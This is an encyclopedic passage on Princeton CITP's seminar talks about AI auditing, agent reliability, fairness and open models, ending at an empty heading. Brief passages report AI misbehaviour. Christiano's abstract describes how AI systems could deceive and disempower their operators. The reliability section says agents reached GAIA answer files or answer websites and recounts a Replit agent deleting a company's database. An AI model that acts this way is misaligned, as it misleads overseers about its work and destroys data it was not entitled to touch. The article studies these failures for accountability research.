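# The Princeton CITP Seminar: Talks on AI Accountability, Policy and Governance

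## How the seminar works and which AI subjects it covers

The CITP Seminar is a weekly research talk at Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), where computer scientists, social scientists and lawyers study how digital technologies affect public life. It takes place around midday on Tuesdays during term. Speakers come from Princeton and elsewhere, and their subjects include internet routing, payment systems and online privacy. Many of the talks since 2023 concern how outsiders can examine AI systems, what the law requires of the people who build and use them, and how these systems change work and knowledge.

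### The centre and its directors

Ed Felten, a Princeton computer scientist, founded CITP in 2005. *Felten to lead new center for IT policy* (The Daily Princetonian, 2005) reported that plans for the centre came out of the engineering school's strategic planning the year before, and that its first subjects would include spyware, electronic voting, medical privacy and internet governance. Ruby Lee, an electrical engineer who had led a task force on these issues, explained the reasoning by analogy: it is hard to make a lock that nobody can break, so people also rely on law and policy to deter thieves.

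CITP belongs jointly to the engineering school and the Princeton School of Public and International Affairs (SPIA), according to *Tech privacy expert Arvind Narayanan to lead Center for Information Technology Policy* (Rouse, 2023). Felten led it for 13 years, apart from two spells in federal government. The sociologist Matthew Salganik then served a three-year term, and Prateek Mittal, a computer engineer, ran the centre for an interim year from July 2022. Arvind Narayanan has been director since 1 July 2023. He is a computer scientist known for work on privacy and on bias in machine learning, and he co-wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*.

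### From lunch talks to the present seminar

The seminar used to be a luncheon series. Princeton CITP's *CITP Luncheon Speaker Series* (2018) announced a talk by Lea Kissner on Tuesday 2 October 2018, from 12:30 to 2:00, in the same room the seminar uses today. Princeton staff and students could walk in, but members of the public needed an invitation. The name had changed by October 2021, when Princeton SPIA's events calendar *Sherrerd Hall* listed two online talks under the title "CITP Seminar".

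CITP's organised work on AI began under the old name, with the launch of an initiative on AI, machine learning and public policy on 19 October 2017. The agenda in Princeton CITP's *Initiative on Artificial Intelligence and Policy* covered fair and governable uses of AI, the economy and jobs, free expression and human rights, the diversity of the AI workforce, and security and privacy. It did not include loss of human control over advanced AI. That December the centre held an event for the initiative at the National Press Club in Washington. According to the programme published by Freedom to Tinker (2017), then CITP's blog, Felten would brief the audience on AI policy and Narayanan would speak on fairness. Most of the AI talks of the following decade fit the initiative's agenda.

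A second initiative, with Princeton's University Center for Human Values, started the same autumn. It brought philosophers, social scientists and computer scientists together with people from companies that own AI technologies. It produced written case studies, four of which Freedom to Tinker published under the name Princeton Dialogues on AI and Ethics. The political theorist Chloé Bakalar and Ben Zevenbergen, a lawyer and visiting specialist at CITP, also gave a talk on the material in the centre's lunch series.

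### Format, recordings and the endorsement notice

The seminars now run from 12:15 to 1:15 on Tuesdays in Room 306 of Sherrerd Hall; in 2023 and early 2024 they began at 12:30. CITP usually livestreams and records the talks, then posts the recordings to its website, its YouTube channel and the university's Media Central channel. These arrangements appear in Princeton CITP's *AI Agents and the Augmentation Agenda* (2026), the announcement of a talk by Narayanan scheduled for 8 September 2026.

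Attendance rules have varied more. For Stephan Rabanser's talk in February 2026, CITP opened the room to Princeton faculty, staff and students and offered everyone else the livestream (Princeton CITP, 2026). In autumn 2023, some talks had a Zoom link that required a university login, and others had no remote option. A year later, the Zoom session for Princeton CITP's *Engineering Theory for Emerging Tech Policymaking* was open to the public. CITP usually records the talks, but it announced that Shazeda Ahmed's 2023 talk on the AI safety community would not be recorded.

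The computer science department's event pages also carry a disclaimer that sponsorship "does not constitute departmental or institutional endorsement" of the programme, the speakers or their views. The version on SPIA's page for Princeton CITP's *AI Agents and the Augmentation Agenda* is narrower and refers to "external speakers or views presented". Both versions accompanied a talk by the centre's own director, Narayanan, so his seminars, like those by visitors, are not official CITP positions.

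### Who speaks

Many speakers already work at the centre. CITP appoints visiting faculty, postdoctoral researchers and "emerging scholars" each year, and has introduced a new group for 2026–27. In autumn 2023, the speakers included Dan Calacci, a CITP postdoc, who gave the talk *Why Data Rights Should be Labor Rights*. Surya Mattu, another speaker, led the centre's Digital Witness Lab, and Alice Marwick was a visiting professor on leave from the University of North Carolina. Ahmed presented unfinished research that she had done with four CITP colleagues. The choice of fellows therefore partly determines what the talks cover.

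Other speakers visit for the day. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius, who spoke in May 2023, is a law professor at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Hilke Schellmann is an investigative reporter and an academic. Princeton CITP's *It Takes a Village to Hold AI Accountable* describes a talk on how she gained access to hiring software and tested it.

### Four terms, explained with a hiring system

Schellmann's subject helps explain the vocabulary of these talks. For example, a company might buy software that scores job applications and passes only the top tenth to a recruiter.

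*Accountability* means that those who build or use the system must answer for what it does. For example, a rejected applicant can find out that software scored her, someone at the company or the vendor has to justify the result, and a regulator or court can impose a penalty if the justification fails. Without a possible penalty, the company would have to explain the result but would risk nothing by giving a bad explanation.

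An *audit* is a structured examination against stated criteria. One auditor might submit pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the scores the software gives them. Another might inspect the vendor instead, asking what data it used and who approved the product for sale. The two auditors can reach different conclusions about the same product.

*Alignment* means making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. The company wants people who will do the job well, but if the vendor trained the software on past recruiters' decisions, the software instead predicts whom those recruiters would have picked. Alignment does not guarantee fairness, because a company that wants to avoid hiring older people could use a perfectly aligned system to do so.

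*AI safety* is the field that tries to prevent severe harm from advanced AI, including loss of human control. A scoring tool poses little danger of that kind. It would become a concern if the company handed all its recruitment to a much more capable system that could act on its own, alter its records and hide its actions from managers.

### The main AI talks, 2023 to 2026

The table below draws on Princeton SPIA's event calendars, Princeton Computer Science's *Center for Information Technology Policy*, and the individual announcements. "Promised" means CITP said beforehand that it would post a recording. Entries are seminars unless marked otherwise.

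| Subject | Date | Speaker | Title | Recording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auditing | 28 Mar 2023 | Jakob Mökander | Auditing Large Language Models | Not stated |
| | 3 Oct 2023 | Surya Mattu | Breaking the Black Box | Promised |
| | 14 Nov 2023 | Danaë Metaxa | The Future of Algorithm Auditing is Sociotechnical | Not stated |
| | 11 Nov 2025 | Samantha Dalal | Talk on local government oversight of algorithms | Promised |
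| | 10 Feb 2026 | Stephan Rabanser | Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability | Promised |
| | Date not listed | Hilke Schellmann | It Takes a Village to Hold AI Accountable | Not stated |
| Fairness, privacy and labour | 18 Apr 2023 | Peter Henderson | Aligning Machine Learning, Law, and Policy (lecture) | Not stated |
| | 9 May 2023 | Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius | Digital Discrimination and the Law in Europe | Not stated |
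| | 31 Oct 2023 | Dan Calacci | Why Data Rights Should be Labor Rights | Promised |
| | 16 Nov 2023 | Miranda Bogen | Closing the Gap (online) | Not stated |
| | 13 Feb 2025 | Not listed | The Hidden Human Labour Powering AI (special event) | Not stated |
| | 18 Feb 2025 | Not listed | The Reach of Fairness | Not stated |
| | 28 Apr 2026 | Not listed | Where Fairness Fails | Not stated |
| | 6 Oct 2026 | Aditya Vashistha | Safe and Trustworthy AI for the Global Majority | Not stated |
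| Security and open models | 2 May 2023 | Not listed | The Societal Impact of Foundation Models | Not stated |
| | 21 Sept 2023 | Several | Responsible and Open Foundation Models (online workshop) | Not stated |
| | 17 Feb 2026 | Not listed | Deepfakes are Dead, Long Live the Deepfakes | Not stated |
| | 15 Oct 2026 | Not listed | From Voluntary Commitments to Mandatory Kill Switches (special event) | Not stated |
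| AI safety | 19 Sept 2023 | Shazeda Ahmed | The Epistemic Culture of AI Safety | None |
| Work and knowledge | 10 Oct 2023 | Kevin Munger | Chatbots for Good and Evil | Not stated |
| | 9 Apr 2024 | Molly Crockett | Producing More While Knowing Less | Not stated |
| | Autumn 2024 | Elliott Ash | Courts of Tomorrow | Not stated |
| | 7 Apr 2026 | Marianne Aubin Le Quéré | Balancing Epistemic Truth with Wellbeing | Promised |
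| | 8 Sept 2026 | Arvind Narayanan | AI Agents and the Augmentation Agenda | Promised |
| | 29 Sept 2026 | Joshua Cohen | Dark Mansions | Promised |
| | 13 Oct 2026 | Liat Krawczyk | From AI Innovation to AI Deployment | Promised |
| | 27 Oct 2026 | Not listed | Mathematical Communities in the Age of AI Generated Proof | Not stated |
| | 12 Nov 2026 | Not listed | Reboot (special event, book talk) | Not stated |
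| | 1 Dec 2026 | Not listed | Examining AI-generated Political Information | Not stated |

The entries from September 2026 onwards are announced talks, with no confirmation that they took place as planned. The programme sometimes changes. Crockett's talk moved from November 2023 to April 2024, and one by the law professor Ryan Calo moved from February to March 2024. For 6 October 2026, CITP first advertised a talk by Vashistha, of Cornell University, titled *Towards Globally Equitable AI* (2026), but the later calendar lists a different title and no speaker.

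### Which subjects recur

AI used to be a minor subject. SPIA's calendar has ten seminars for autumn 2022, not counting one that CITP postponed, and only one of them mentions AI in its title. Five of the six seminars that CITP announced for October to December 2026 mention AI in their titles.

Talks on auditing and fairness recur year after year, often by speakers who study a particular setting such as hiring, gig work or public services. CITP has covered open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, mostly outside the weekly seminar. It held a day-long online workshop on them with Stanford University in 2023 and announced a special event on regulating model weights for October 2026.

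The group on work and knowledge is the most varied and has grown fastest. Ash's talk reported a randomised field experiment with Pakistan's Federal Judicial Academy on AI in judges' work. Aubin Le Quéré's talk was about citizens who need reliable news to vote or protest but find the available news hard to make sense of and tiring to follow. Krawczyk discussed the institutions an economy needs before the benefits of new AI tools spread widely.

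Cohen, a political philosopher, asked whether AI can originate ideas. The abstract of *Dark Mansions* sets out three tiers: transmitting what people already know, inventing within a problem that somebody else has framed, and creating a new framework. A third-tier framework must be historically new and help reorganise later work. Cohen's example is Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose methods reshaped parts of number theory. Cohen asks whether a current AI system trained only on mathematics from before 1987 could have found such a strategy, and gives reasons to doubt it. Cohen credits AI with a growing number of striking second-tier results, including the refutation of the unit-distance conjecture, but finds no third-tier case.

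That was a judgement on the record as of September 2026, and the definition makes it hard for a recent result to count. Later work takes years to reorganise around a new framework, so one that an AI system produced this year would fail the second condition for now, however good it was. The absence of third-tier cases is therefore weak evidence about what the systems can do. Cohen's argument that current approaches offer no clear route to such innovation is stronger, because it does not depend on how much time has passed.

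The seminars rarely cover AI safety in the sense of severe harm or loss of control. Ahmed's seminar is the only one in the table devoted to it, and she spoke about the community of people who work on AI safety, including their forums, forecasts and prize competitions. None of the listed titles mentions a technical method for aligning a model.

### The separate alignment seminar

Researchers who do work on such methods have had another venue at Princeton, the Princeton AI Alignment and Safety Seminar, which began in 2024 as an online series with a talk every two weeks. Its organisers post recordings to the YouTube channel of Princeton Language and Intelligence, the university's initiative on large language models. The two series are easy to confuse because they have similar names and share a campus. On 19 March 2024, CITP hosted Calo at 12:30 in Sherrerd Hall, and the alignment seminar opened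 online at 2:00 with Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center.

Christiano's talk for the Princeton AI Alignment and Safety Seminar was titled *Catastrophic Misalignment of Large Language Models* (2024). In the abstract, he said he would describe two possible ways AI systems could come to deceive and disempower the people operating them, review the evidence so far, and explain how anyone could become confident that the risk was under control. The other speakers in the first line-up included Dan Hendrycks, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt, all known for technical work on AI.

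## Talks on auditing and testing AI systems

One company usually trains a large language model, and many others build products on it. That makes the model harder to audit than the hiring software described above, which had one vendor and one use. Four CITP speakers discussed whom to audit, whether to study users as well, how to test a product from outside, and how to measure whether an AI system is dependable.

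### Auditing the provider, the model and the product

Jakob Mökander, then an Oxford doctoral student and visiting scholar at CITP, gave his seminar on 28 March 2023. The announcement, Princeton University's *Auditing Large Language Model*, described the research as work in progress and invited feedback. *Auditing Large Language Models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) sets out the full proposal, in which independent outsiders would carry out three kinds of audit. The proposal is based on a review of earlier work on AI auditing, and the paper reports no trial of it on a real company.

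Suppose a vendor sells software that ranks job applicants, built on another company's language model. In a *governance audit*, the auditors examine the company that trained the model. They review how it manages risk, document the model's development and establish who is responsible for what. They need access to staff, internal documents and training data. They might discover that nobody checked the data for private records, or that the company has a risky project it does not discuss in public. Testing only the finished model would be unlikely to reveal either.

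In a *model audit*, auditors test the model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it for a product. Mökander and colleagues suggest starting with four characteristics: performance across many tasks, robustness to unexpected inputs, resistance to attempts to extract training data, and truthfulness. For truthfulness, an auditor could use TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions in 38 subject areas, although a good score does not guarantee truthful answers in a specialised field. A model audit can reveal that a model repeats somebody's social security number, even if the company's written procedures look sound.

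In an *application audit*, auditors examine the ranking software and keep monitoring it after release. The vendor might have instructed a sound model to favour recent graduates, which would push older applicants down the list. The model's developer and its auditors might not know about this. The auditors at each layer are supposed to use one another's findings. For example, those monitoring the ranking software would report problems to the model's developer, and the governance auditors would check that the developer had a plan for handling them.

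Mökander and colleagues want auditors to be independent of the company and also to work closely with it. Internal auditors may collude with colleagues, and managers can ignore advice that threatens profits, but outside auditors need the company's data and expertise. The authors accept that close collaboration raises doubts about independence. One of their examples suggests that such collaboration is not always necessary. After a study found that commercial gender-classification systems were less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men, the vendors quickly improved them, and publishing the results seems to have been enough to prompt the change.

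A larger gap is in what happens after an audit. The authors deliberately leave open who should do the auditing and how to make companies act on the results. Governance reports would go mainly to the company's own managers and would usually stay private, though auditors could pass selected evidence to law enforcers and product developers. An auditor could therefore find a serious fault and have no way to get it corrected. The authors also acknowledge that people disagree about what counts as fairness or hate speech, so auditors have no agreed standard. Developers of open models may retrain and re-upload them continually, so it is unclear when to audit them.

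In 2023 the proposal went further than most laws. New York City's Local Law 144 required independent audits of companies that used AI to inform employment decisions, but the EU's AI Act was still a draft. Since 2 August 2026, the Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (The Next Web, 2026). The 2023 proposal did not cover penalties. However, the Commission's power to inspect a model is different from a standing requirement that independent auditors examine the company, the model and every product.

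### Studying users along with the system

Danaë Metaxa gave a talk titled *The Future of Algorithm Auditing is Sociotechnical* on 14 November 2023. A sociotechnical audit studies the people who use a system as well as the software, because each affects the other. In hiring, for example, an auditor who looked only at the software's scores could not tell whether a small error mattered. The error can keep someone from getting the job if the recruiter reads only the ten highest-ranked applications, but it may do no harm if the recruiter reads them all.

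Targeted advertising is a good subject for this approach. In a conventional audit, the auditor might create accounts with different browsing histories and compare the adverts each one receives. This would show how the system treats different profiles, but not whether targeting works on people. To test that, the auditor could recruit volunteers, record the adverts they normally see and then replace those adverts with ones chosen for somebody else. If the volunteers were just as interested in the replacements, advertisers would have a weaker case for collecting personal data. The study would need to last long enough to separate the effect of targeting from that of familiarity, since people may come to like any advert they see repeatedly.

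Such audits are slower and harder to generalise from than tests on artificial accounts. People who agree to let researchers monitor their browsing may differ from those who refuse. The method also requires changing what people experience, which is tolerable with adverts but much harder to justify with job applications, where a volunteer could lose work.

### Testing hiring tools from outside

Hilke Schellmann, an associate professor of journalism at New York University, tests hiring technology independently of the companies that sell it. Princeton CITP announced that her seminar would offer a roadmap for future joint research by journalists and academics. CITP planned not to livestream or record the talk.

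Mökander and colleagues would call an investigation without privileged access an *adversarial* audit. They associate adversarial audits with exposing harm and collaborative audits with providing assurance. An adversarial tester does not need to know how the software works. For instance, she could give an automated interviewer answers unrelated to its questions and see what score she gets. A high score would be strong evidence that the software was not measuring what its vendor advertised.

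One such result proves that a failure can happen, but gives little idea of how often. The vendor can reply that the tester used the product in an unusual way, or that a later version has fixed the fault. Academic partners can help by repeating the test with many people and varying one feature at a time. Reporters have other advantages, including sources inside companies and a large audience for the results.

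Asking a system the same question repeatedly can also reveal a fault that a single test would miss. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) recounts how New York City's chatbot for advising businesses gave different incorrect answers to ten journalists who asked it the same question. The paper offers a way to measure this kind of inconsistency.

### Four parts of reliability

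Stephan Rabanser, a postdoctoral researcher at Princeton, presented *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* on 10 February 2026. AI agents are systems built on language models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Developers usually report an agent's average success rate. According to the seminar announcement, the talk addressed whether agents had also become more dependable as that rate rose.

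Rabanser and his co-authors, including CITP director Arvind Narayanan, looked at how engineers assess aircraft, nuclear plants, cars and industrial processes. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into twelve metrics.

| Dimension | What the researchers measure | Example of poor reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action in the same order, and cost about the same | An agent approves a refund in three runs and denies it in two |
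| Robustness | Accuracy after tool faults, format changes or rewording, as a share of normal accuracy | An agent understands "cancel my subscription" but not "end my plan" |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate and is higher for successes than for failures | An agent is right 55% of the time when it reports 90% confidence |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks set rules, and how severe the violations are | An agent permanently deletes shared documents |

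The overall reliability score is the average of the first three dimensions. The researchers report safety separately because an average could hide a rare catastrophe. They define safety narrowly, as limited harm when an agent makes a mistake on a legitimate task. The study does not cover deliberate attacks or the alignment of the agent's goals.

### Two agents with the same success rate

Suppose two agents both have an average success rate of 80%. Agent A has an 80% chance of success on every run of every task, and the runs are independent, so its chance of passing five runs in a row is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Agent B always solves the same 80% of tasks and always fails the rest.

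Agent A has a 99.97% chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts. Agent B solves 80% of tasks on every attempt and never solves the other 20%.

The researchers' outcome-consistency metric gives the two agents different scores. For each task, they calculate (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed, and then average over all tasks. A task scores 1 if every run has the same outcome and 0 if half of them succeed. Agent B scores 1. Agent A scores 0.36 over a very large number of runs, but would score about 0.49 on average with the study's five runs per task, because outcomes in small samples tend to be more one-sided than the underlying odds.

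Agent B is easier to manage if its user knows which tasks it fails, because a person can do those instead. Agent A is more useful when someone can check the result and try again, but retrying doesn't help if the first attempt has already sent money to the wrong customer. Consistency therefore matters most when mistakes are hard to detect or reverse.

The first public version of the study used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task on which any runs disagreed. Agent A would have scored about 0.33 over five runs. Four readers independently reported the error, and Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which publishes the results online, now uses the corrected formula. Outcome consistency ranged from 30% to 75% in an early summary and from 55% to 87% in the corrected table, which also covers newer models.

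### What the researchers tested and found

The researchers used two benchmarks, or standard sets of tasks. They took 165 questions from GAIA that require web browsing, working with files and reasoning in several steps. They also used the airline tasks from τ-bench, in which agents deal with simulated customers. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the main analysis covers the remaining 26.

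Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded the instructions, simulated technical faults and changed data formats. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the agent had broken any rules and how serious its errors were.

The seminar abstract covered 12 models and 18 months of progress, over which, it claimed, "reliability has barely budged". The final version of the study covers models released between March 2024 and May 2026:

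- **OpenAI:** GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, o1, GPT-5.2 (at two reasoning settings) and GPT-5.5
- **Google:** Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2.5 Flash, 3.1 Pro and 3.5 Flash
- **Anthropic:** Claude 3 Haiku, 3.5 Haiku, Sonnet 4, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7

The newer models were considerably more accurate, but their reliability improved more slowly. Reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench leaves agents fewer ways to go wrong, whereas a slight misreading of a GAIA question can lead to an entirely different web search.

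In the tracker's table, overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 and accuracy from 16.7% to 80.0%. More accurate agents are not always more reliable. An agent with 27.6% accuracy has a reliability score of 0.76, while another with 52.8% accuracy scores 0.73. The least accurate agent scores 0.80 for outcome consistency, largely because it keeps failing the same tasks.

Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways of solving a task.

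Recent models have become better at estimating their overall success rate, but have improved less at identifying which of their answers are wrong. The researchers measure this by comparing an agent's confidence on successes and failures, with a score of 0.5 being no better than chance. Scores range from 0.54 to 0.75, and the most accurate agent in the table has one of the two lowest, so its confidence ratings would give a user little help in deciding which answers to check.

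Most agents coped well with technical faults but less well with reworded instructions. But the fault test was mild. The published procedure starts a fault in 20% of tool calls, then makes up to three automatic retries with success rates of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 2% of calls would end in an error that the agent had to deal with. The researchers say that their tests cover few of the disruptions agents meet in real use.

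Safety improved more clearly. The newest models broke fewer rules, and severe violations were rare. Incorrect charges and refunds remained the most common problem on τ-bench.

### How much weight the results can bear

The claim that reliability has barely moved depends partly on the scale used. The shortfall from perfect reliability is 0.31 for the lowest-scoring agent in the table and 0.13 for the highest-scoring, a 58% reduction. The failure rate is 83.3% for the least accurate agent and 20.0% for the most accurate, a 76% reduction. These figures compare the worst and best agents, not the oldest and newest, but they show a much smaller gap between the improvements in reliability and accuracy. It is safer to say that reliability has improved more slowly than accuracy, rather than that it has "barely budged".

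Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan make a similar concession in *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, an essay for general readers. If the trend continued in a straight line, agents would reach perfect reliability in about three years. They doubt it will, because they expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%. They think accuracy would have to reach 99.9% to 99.999% to make the other measures unnecessary for high-stakes work without supervision. They do not believe that agents based on language models are on course to reach that level, though the study cannot settle whether they are right.

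The authors had a stake in the outcome, since slow gains in reliability fit Narayanan and Kapoor's view of AI as a "normal technology" that spreads gradually. To limit the effect of their expectations, they fixed the list of metrics before running the experiments.

A reviewer on PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, praised the study but questioned its equal weighting of the metrics, which makes little sense for a bank that cares far more about wrong payments than about varying costs. The reviewer also objected to relying on agents' own confidence ratings and on a language model's judgement of harm. Rabanser and colleagues replied that most users of commercial models have no practical alternative to self-rated confidence, but accepted that people should check the language model's judgements.

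Another problem with the predictability score is that it can rise simply because accuracy does. The overall figure uses the Brier score, which depends on the squared difference between stated confidence and the result. An agent that correctly reports a 50% chance of success on every task scores 0.75. If its accuracy and stated confidence both rise to 90%, it scores 0.91, although it still cannot tell its successes from its failures. Some of the measured improvement in reliability may therefore come from higher accuracy, which supports the paper's argument that dependability needs separate attention.

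The testing software caused problems too. While preparing the final version, the researchers found that agents could reach a file containing the GAIA answers, and that many had gone to websites where the answers were posted. A missing component had also made agents fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet. The researchers fixed these faults, but earlier GAIA results should be read with caution. They also used only one software set-up for each benchmark, and a different one could change an agent's reliability.

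The authors argue that their metrics could have warned of real failures, including those of New York's chatbot and a Replit coding agent that deleted a company's database in July 2025. They matched the metrics to these incidents afterwards and did not test the systems involved, so this shows only that the metrics are relevant. Developers have also released stronger models since May 2026, and the study does not show whether those are more reliable.

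Even so, the metrics could give auditors more information than an average score. Princeton University researchers offered their framework as a way to measure properties such as robustness in comments on a draft guide to benchmark evaluation from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Rabanser and colleagues also suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before they let an agent work unsupervised, much as aircraft need certification before they enter service. A coding assistant whose user reviews every suggestion could be held to a lower standard than an agent that issues refunds by itself.

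## Talks on fairness, workers' data and open models

An auditor testing hiring software for fairness first has to decide what fairness means, and people disagree about that, as Mökander and colleagues acknowledged. Three CITP speakers have argued that the usual statistical approach leaves out something important. Other talks have covered who should control data about workers and whether developers who publish their models should follow the same rules as those who keep them private.

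### What a fairness measure compares

A statistical fairness measure compares a system's results for different groups of people. Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for jobs, and hiring software picks some of them to interview.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidates among the 100 applicants | 50 | 20 |
| Good candidates the software picks | 40 | 16 |
| Weak candidates the software picks | 10 | 16 |
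| Total picked | 50 | 32 |

The software picks 80% of the good candidates and 20% of the weak ones in both groups, so it passes a measure that compares error rates. It fails a measure that compares selection rates, because it picks 50% of Group A and only 32% of Group B. It also fails a measure that compares how often its picks are right, because 80% of its picks from Group A are good candidates and only 50% of those from Group B are.

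Researchers proved in 2016 and 2017 that if one group has a larger share of good candidates than another and the predictions are imperfect, no system can give both groups the same error rates and the same share of picks that turn out to be right. Better programming would not remove this conflict, so somebody has to choose which measure matters.

### Andrews: the measures rest on false premises

Mel Andrews, a philosopher of science affiliated with Princeton's AI Lab, argues that the problem starts before anyone makes that choice. Andrews gave a seminar on 2 December 2025, and the abstract of Princeton CITP's *False Promises & False Premises of Fair Machine Learning* (2025) outlines the argument.

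Andrews begins with the purpose of machine learning in high-stakes decisions, which is to learn something about the world, such as who will do a job well. Hiring software is therefore a model of real people and workplaces. Andrews calls fairness measures a "metamodeling" technique because they evaluate how well such a model succeeds. A measure can guide conduct only if it evaluates the model properly, and what counts as proper depends on the goal. Andrews proposes conditions that a measure must meet for a given goal, and concludes that the standard use of fairness measures does not meet them.

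The abstract does not list the conditions, but the hiring example suggests how a measure could fail. Developers rarely know who is good at a job, so they use a substitute such as managers' ratings. Suppose the first row of the table comes from such ratings, and the managers wrongly rated ten good people in Group B as weak. Group B actually has 30 good candidates. If the software picks those ten at the same 20% rate as others rated weak, it picks 18 of the 30, or 60%, compared with 80% in Group A. The error-rate measure would still show equality because it relies on the same faulty ratings as the software.

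In *The Immortal Science of ML*, Andrews (2025) disputes the wider belief that machine learning can draw conclusions from data without theory, arguing that it always needs concepts or theory to get started. In hiring, one such piece of theory is the assumption that a manager's rating indicates good work, and nobody can test that assumption by comparing error rates.

This objection is serious for a vendor who presents equal error rates as proof of fairness, but less so for an auditor who uses the numbers as a warning sign. The auditor can calculate a gap in selection rates without any ratings, and a large gap is worth investigating whatever caused it. Sahlgren, of Tampere University in Finland, defends a similar middle position against critics who consider fairness measures irrelevant in an unjust society. He treats idealised measures as complementary to methods that start from existing injustice.

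The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that even relying on accurate data may perpetuate unfairness. If Group B has fewer good candidates because its members went to worse schools, accurate software will pass that disadvantage on.

### Liu: a wider idea of fairness

Lydia Liu, an assistant professor at Princeton who studies machine learning theory, gave a more constructive account on 18 February 2025. She drew on the political philosopher John Rawls, who saw a just society as fair cooperation among free and equal people. According to the abstract of Princeton CITP's *The Reach of Fairness* (2025), she would extend the discussion of fairness in three directions.

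Some discrimination does not involve the subordination of a group. Hiring software might reject people because of the layout of their CVs, which would be arbitrary even if it affected every ethnic group equally. Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius described a legal version of this problem in his May 2023 seminar. An insurer's pricing can reinforce economic inequality without singling out people by ethnicity or gender, and he argued that European non-discrimination and data protection law leaves serious gaps in such cases.

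Liu would also look at equality of opportunity beyond a single organisation's decisions, which would bring in applicants' schooling. Finally, she would consider aspects of fairness other than equal opportunity. For example, even a perfectly fair contest for jobs could leave the losers without enough to live on.

In the second half of the talk, Liu raised the concern that experiments on automated decisions often simplify how people decide, which can bias the results. For example, researchers might show a recruiter the software's scores for a random half of the applicants and compare the two halves. But if the recruiter has only ten interview slots, giving one to an applicant with a high score leaves one fewer for the others. The comparison would then exaggerate how much showing the scores helps applicants.

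### Vertesi: fairness work can strengthen the companies

Janet Vertesi, a Princeton sociologist of science and technology, gave *Where Fairness Fails* on 28 April 2026, based on joint work with danah boyd, Alex Taylor and Ben Shestakovsky (Princeton CITP, 2026). In the abstract, she shifts the focus from how AI systems behave to the economic power behind them. She argues that the present moment has less to do with a revolutionary technology than with companies making markets and taking control of networks and infrastructure that others need. She expects lasting inequality as a result, and argues that some research on ethics and fairness helps the companies instead of restraining them.

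For example, if critics persuade a hiring software vendor to correct a biased score, employers may feel safer buying the product. Once most of them depend on it, the vendor can set terms that neither employers nor governments can easily refuse. This is plausible, but evidence of bias can also put buyers off, and the abstract includes no cases to show which effect is larger. Vertesi's warning about dependence also holds if AI is impressive, since employers would have more reason to rely on a more capable system.

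The three speakers would probably give different advice to an employer whose vendor had just equalised its error rates. Andrews would want evidence that the ratings measure good work. Liu would want a realistic trial and ask what happened to applicants before and after the decision. Vertesi would ask who controls hiring once every employer uses the product, and might regard the vendor's correction as part of the problem. Better evidence could in principle satisfy Andrews but would not address Vertesi's concerns. Liu and Vertesi disagree most sharply. Liu expects a broader idea of fairness to improve how organisations use algorithms, whereas Vertesi thinks researchers who concentrate on the algorithms may be helping to entrench them.

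### Calacci: workers need data as a group

On 31 October 2023, Dan Calacci spoke about workers whose employers monitor and manage them with software, including Uber and Lyft drivers and warehouse staff. Calacci was also concerned with power, but looked to the law for part of the remedy. In the Princeton CITP abstract, Calacci argues that most data protection and AI rules in the US and EU either exclude workers or fail to meet their needs. The rules protect the individual "data subject", whereas workers mainly want data so that they can collectively gain more control over their work.

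Calacci described workers already using existing laws and technology to put pressure on companies. For example, a driver who suspects a pay cut might use her legal right to see her own trip records. She could not tell from those records alone whether the company had changed its formula or she had just had a bad month. If 500 drivers pooled their records, they could compare similar trips before and after a given date and bargain over what they found.

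Individual rights still matter because the drivers must obtain their records before they can pool them. Pooled trip data can reveal where a driver lives and when she is out, so a collective right would need rules on who represents the workers and whether someone can refuse to take part.

European law has since moved part of the way toward the control that Calacci described. The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, entitles both individual workers and their representatives to information about the automated systems that platforms use to monitor and manage people. It gave member states until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. But it applies to platform work, not to warehouses or offices in general, and a right to information and consultation falls short of control. In the US, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026),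 Congress had not agreed on any general framework for AI by July 2026, which left the subject to state laws and general statutes.

### The 2023 workshop and the question of added risk

CITP's work on open models began with an online workshop that it held with Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models on 21 September 2023. Foundation models are large models that other developers adapt for their own products. The organisers brought together people who had worked on responsible release, veterans of open-source software and specialists in technology policy.

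Sayash Kapoor, the Princeton contact for the workshop, then wrote *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* with 24 co-authors from 16 organisations. WITSA, a technology industry association, later held a webinar on the paper. The paper's main idea is *marginal risk*, which is how much an open model adds to the harm that people could already do with closed models or older technology. If a fraudster can already find everything he needs with a search engine, an open model that gives him the same information adds little risk. An assessment can still find a high marginal risk, and the result for one model is little evidence of the risk from a much stronger successor.

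### Brooks and "shadow regulation"

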